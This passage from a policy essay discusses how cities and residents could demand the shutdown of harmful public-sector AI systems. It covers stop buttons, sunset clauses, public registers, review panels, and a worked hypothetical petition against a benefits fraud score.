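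These results show that a correction can require little sacrifice, but Mushkani used synthetic data and started from controllers that underserved the people the override was meant to protect. The simulations also applied the override automatically when a number crossed its limit, so they can't show whether a real civic board would act in time or whether residents would know to ask it to.

Mushkani also offers a proof that if the fallback keeps the ratio within the limit at every moment, the ratio stays within the limit over any longer period. This does not follow if the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose the fallback cuts everyone's supply by 50 per cent in the evening and 10 per cent at midday, so the ratio is always 1. The vulnerable group wants 90 units in the evening and 10 at midday, and loses 46 of its 100. Everyone else wants 100 in the evening and 900 at midday, and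 loses 140 of 1,000, or 14 per cent. The ratio over both periods is about 3.3. A city would have to check the ratio over the whole period as well as at each moment.

### Permission that runs out

An override deals with a system that has started to do harm, while a broader proposal, the "Right to AI", would give people a say from the beginning. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape their city. They argue that the public needs to take part in decisions that affect it, that systems trained on large datasets can overlook minorities, that AI influences what people believe, and that the public produces much of the data. The first two arguments support a power to stop a system more directly than the last, which might instead support a share of the profits.

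They describe four levels of public control. At the lowest, people are customers who may fill in a survey. At the second, companies take some account of feedback, and at the third, governments set rules. At the highest, citizens oversee AI through assemblies and shared ownership of data.

In the doctoral thesis *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) turns this into rules for cities. The right includes the authority to decommission a system. It also requires a city to get new authorisation before using a system for a new purpose or on new groups of people. Under that rule, San Diego's police would have needed approval before using the city's traffic-monitoring streetlights to investigate crime.

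Mushkani's thesis proposes that panels of 12 to 18 residents review each system, usually every quarter. Mushkani sometimes writes of the panels' "pause authority", but in the detailed design they only recommend a pause, and a council committee authorises high-impact systems. This arrangement is well short of citizen control. The thesis focuses on planning and design, and leaves the extra rules needed for law enforcement to others. No city has yet tested the whole procedure, from buying a system to retiring it.

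A sunset clause would make a city reconsider a system even if nobody complained. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that public bodies evaluate a system after, say, three years and consider abolishing it if the results were disappointing or the risks too great. A stricter clause would end permission automatically unless the council voted to renew it. Under that rule, San Francisco could not have left 31 technologies in use for years without an approved policy.

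Under automatic expiry, a council with dozens of renewals on its agenda may approve them all without reading the evidence. Three years is also too long to wait when a system is doing serious harm. Michigan's unemployment software made more than 22,000 fraud findings in about two years. A sunset clause would therefore also need an emergency stop.

### What AI law already requires

Existing AI law contains few such powers. Perez examined forty instruments and found a binding stop requirement in seven. Only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law and an older Korean law on information technology. The other four deal with a service or a particular use. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has removed a system's ability to label AI-generated content.

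In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A faulty benefits score would seldom meet that condition. Vietnam's law is more useful here because it lets state agencies suspend a system after a serious incident.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or a similar procedure, that halts them in a safe state, but it doesn't settle who among the public can require its use. The organisation using the system appoints the person who can press the button, and must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as the supplier instructs may be dangerous. Regulators can order a supplier to withdraw or recall a system, but Perez finds that they have no power over the stop function itself. A resident can complain to a regulator, but the regulator only has to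 take the complaint into account.

If a city uses a system to score benefit claimants, a city employee can shut the system down, and the city decides whether there is reason to do so. The rules for high-risk welfare systems don't apply until December 2027 in any case.

Perez wants the law to require everyone who controls part of an AI system to keep the ability to stop it, under a plan that binds them all before launch. He also wants independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models, dispute a developer's findings and get an answer from the regulator. Officials issuing an emergency order would have to give reasons and set conditions for restarting, and the order would expire after a short time unless they showed again that it was necessary. He designed these rules mainly for AI agents that act across several companies' computers, but most would also suit a benefits score.

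### Who could demand a stop, and on what evidence?

A right to shut down a system needs holders who will use it, and a power that belongs to everyone can go unused if nobody has a duty to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them could have. He died ten days later. A city could let a fixed number of affected people demand a stop and require a named official to answer within days. People who cannot vote in local elections should also hold this right, since software can score or film them too.

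People also need to know which systems they can object to. New Orleans officials told council members that the city had no facial recognition while detectives were getting results from other agencies. A public register should list every system whose results city staff use, whoever owns it, with its approved purposes, supplier, fallback and expiry date. It should also record serious errors. California, New York and the EU make companies report some AI incidents to officials, but Perez found that none provides for publishing the individual reports.

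The right should include a trigger that obliges somebody to decide whether to keep the system. Chicago's police kept their list of likely shooters and victims for three years after an unfavourable evaluation, and nothing forced them to respond to the evaluation. A city could publish limits in advance, such as a maximum rate of false accusations or a maximum difference between groups, and require a review whenever a system exceeded one. Residents should also be able to start a review with their own evidence, because the city may be measuring the wrong thing.

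The standard of proof should rise with the length of the shutdown. Credible evidence of serious and continuing harm should be enough for a short one. Keeping the system off because it is faulty should require an auditor to find it more likely than not that the fault exists and matters. A single wrong decision would normally call for correcting it, and Perez would reserve a shutdown for systematic errors.

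A council should be able to stop using a tool that residents don't want without proving that the tool is faulty. License plate readers can work perfectly and still record the movements of everyone who drives past. A shutdown right that always required evidence of malfunction would give communities less power than San Diego's council already has.

### What should happen during and after a stop?

An interim stop has to protect everyone the system affects. Robodebt's averaging method stayed in use after repeated tribunal rulings against it because the welfare agency applied each ruling only to the person concerned. But the stop should cover only the harmful function. Michigan ended automatic fraud findings while still using the same software to process claims. Perez also proposes a delay before some automated actions become irreversible, so a benefits office might keep paying people while it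 checks an accusation against them.

The city must also be able to carry out the shutdown. Its contract should let the city disconnect the system itself and check that the system has stopped. Otherwise, cameras may keep recording after the city has ordered them off, as happened in Eugene.

Staff need a fallback before the system goes live. OxRec kept running for months after the probation service's directors learned of its errors, partly because there was no fallback. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption. A hospital, for example, would need enough staff and equipment to triage patients. For a benefits office, the minimum might be paying every current claimant on time. An annual rehearsal would show whether staff could do this without the system.

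The reviewer should be independent of both the department and the supplier. In New Orleans, the police themselves dismissed a complaint about their requests to Project NOLA. The reviewer would need the code, the test results and a sample of past decisions, as well as the power to end an unjustified stop early. The supplier should also be able to appeal quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, but the stop would remain in force during the appeal.

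Restart conditions should apply to any replacement that does the same job. The order should describe the forbidden practice as well as name the software. Otherwise, the practice may continue under other rules, as neighbourhood profiling did after the SyRI judgment. Before a restart, the reviewer should test the corrected system, and the council should publicly approve its return.

A city should start repairing the harm from past decisions as soon as it stops a system. Michigan took seven years after stopping its system to agree to pay damages. The stop order could set a date for reopening affected cases and require the city to preserve the records. Keeping records longer creates a privacy risk, so staff should be able to open them only for review and compensation.

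### A petition against a benefits score

In a hypothetical city, officials use a fraud score to choose 100 of the city's 8,000 benefit recipients to investigate each week. After 50 weeks, a charity notices that the city has investigated many of its clients soon after they moved into a women's refuge. The public register lists a recent change of address as one of the score's inputs. City law lets 2 per cent of recipients, or 160 people, demand that the city stop using the score. The charity collects 170 signatures and submits them with 30 case files.

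Two days later, an independent reviewer finds the evidence credible and orders a 14-day stop. During the stop, staff randomly choose whom to investigate, and all payments continue. Auditors examine 400 past investigations and find that 48, or 12 per cent, began because the software treated a move to a refuge as a sign of fraud. If the sample is typical, about 600 of the 5,000 investigations should never have started. On the last day of the stop, the council votes 8 to 5 to keep the score off until the city has corrected it and an auditor has tested it again. It also tells the benefits office to reopen old cases.

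Fourteen days is enough only if the city keeps its code and records ready for inspection. If the city withholds them, the stop should continue, because otherwise the city could defeat the petition by waiting for the deadline to pass.

The reviewer could also have been wrong to order the stop. Suppose the score was sound, and investigators using it would find overpayments in 15 of every 100 investigations, compared with 10 under random selection. In two weeks without the score, they would miss 10 overpayments. If each is worth €1,500 and the disruption takes €5,000 of staff time, the wrongful stop costs €20,000.

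Stopping a system late can cost much more. Suppose the faulty score makes ten people a week lose payments they are owed, and each case costs €1,000 in debts, late rent and administration. Each week of delay then costs €10,000, and a delay of half a year costs €260,000.

If p is the probability that the score is faulty, stopping it is worthwhile when p × the harm prevented is greater than (1 − p) × €20,000. Without a stop, the argument might last 26 weeks. Stopping a faulty score would then prevent €260,000 of harm, so a stop would be worthwhile if p were above about 7 per cent. If auditors would settle the matter in two weeks anyway, the stop would prevent only €20,000 of harm, and p would have to be above 50 per cent.

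A city that can guarantee a quick audit can therefore demand stronger evidence before it stops a system. The calculation also treats every euro alike, but the city can absorb €20,000 more easily than a family can absorb a missed rent payment. This is a reason to stop using the score on weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Could the right do more harm than good?

A majority could use a shutdown right to remove a system that a minority needs. In Mushkani's simulated streets, drivers lose a few seconds so that pedestrians can cross sooner, and drivers might well outvote the older people who benefit. A majority can also keep a system that harms other people, as most of Rotterdam's councillors were willing to do with SyRI.

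A small group should be able to trigger a temporary shutdown and an audit without winning a vote. The council should not be able to restart a system that the reviewer found unlawful, or remove a service that disabled people depend on without an adequate replacement. These rules would protect minorities from faulty or unlawful systems. They wouldn't help much against a system that is lawful, accurate and popular with everyone else, because a minority could force the council to hear its objections but the council could still keep the system.

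Fear and lobbying could also decide the outcome. One shocking news story might produce a petition, and a supplier might secretly fund a campaign against a rival's product. Mushkani acknowledges that a real system would have to guard against "strategic overrides". A city could require petitioners to disclose who paid for their campaign, and refuse a second interim stop based on the same evidence. Perez notes that misusing an emergency control on a railway can lead to a fine, but a similar fine here would probably deter benefit claimants more than companies. No procedure can stop councillors from responding to fear in a final vote. Fear of crime can also lead a council to buy a system, and it may have contributed to New Orleans lifting its facial recognition ban.

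A halt may also delay payments or police investigations. If the invented city's software paid benefits rather than checking them, a sudden stop could leave 8,000 households without money. Paying everyone the same amount as the month before would avoid most of that harm, though the city would have to correct some errors later. Police could keep evidence they had already saved, as they did in San Diego, but might still lose a lead on a missing person. The council would have to accept that loss or write a narrow exception and require police to log each use. A petition shouldn't be able to halt a system such as emergency dispatch until its fallback has passed a test. Until then, the city could correct the fault with the system running.

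Companies may object to hundreds of different local rules, but a right limited to a city's own use of software would avoid much of this problem. Cities could also adopt the same forms, deadlines and audit standards. Shared systems are harder to handle, because one town shouldn't be able to switch off a national probation tool for everyone. Its residents could instead have the right to start a review by a national body that can switch it off.

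The council may not speak for the people affected either. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check against the advice of a panel that included benefit recipients. A similar panel could have the power to order an interim stop, while the elected council kept the final decision. Mushkani would pay panel members, provide childcare and translation, and record their disagreements so that a majority view didn't hide them. A panel of 12 to 18 people will still leave some experiences out. Its members would also face more lobbying once they could stop a system, so they would need fixed terms and strict conflict-of-interest rules.
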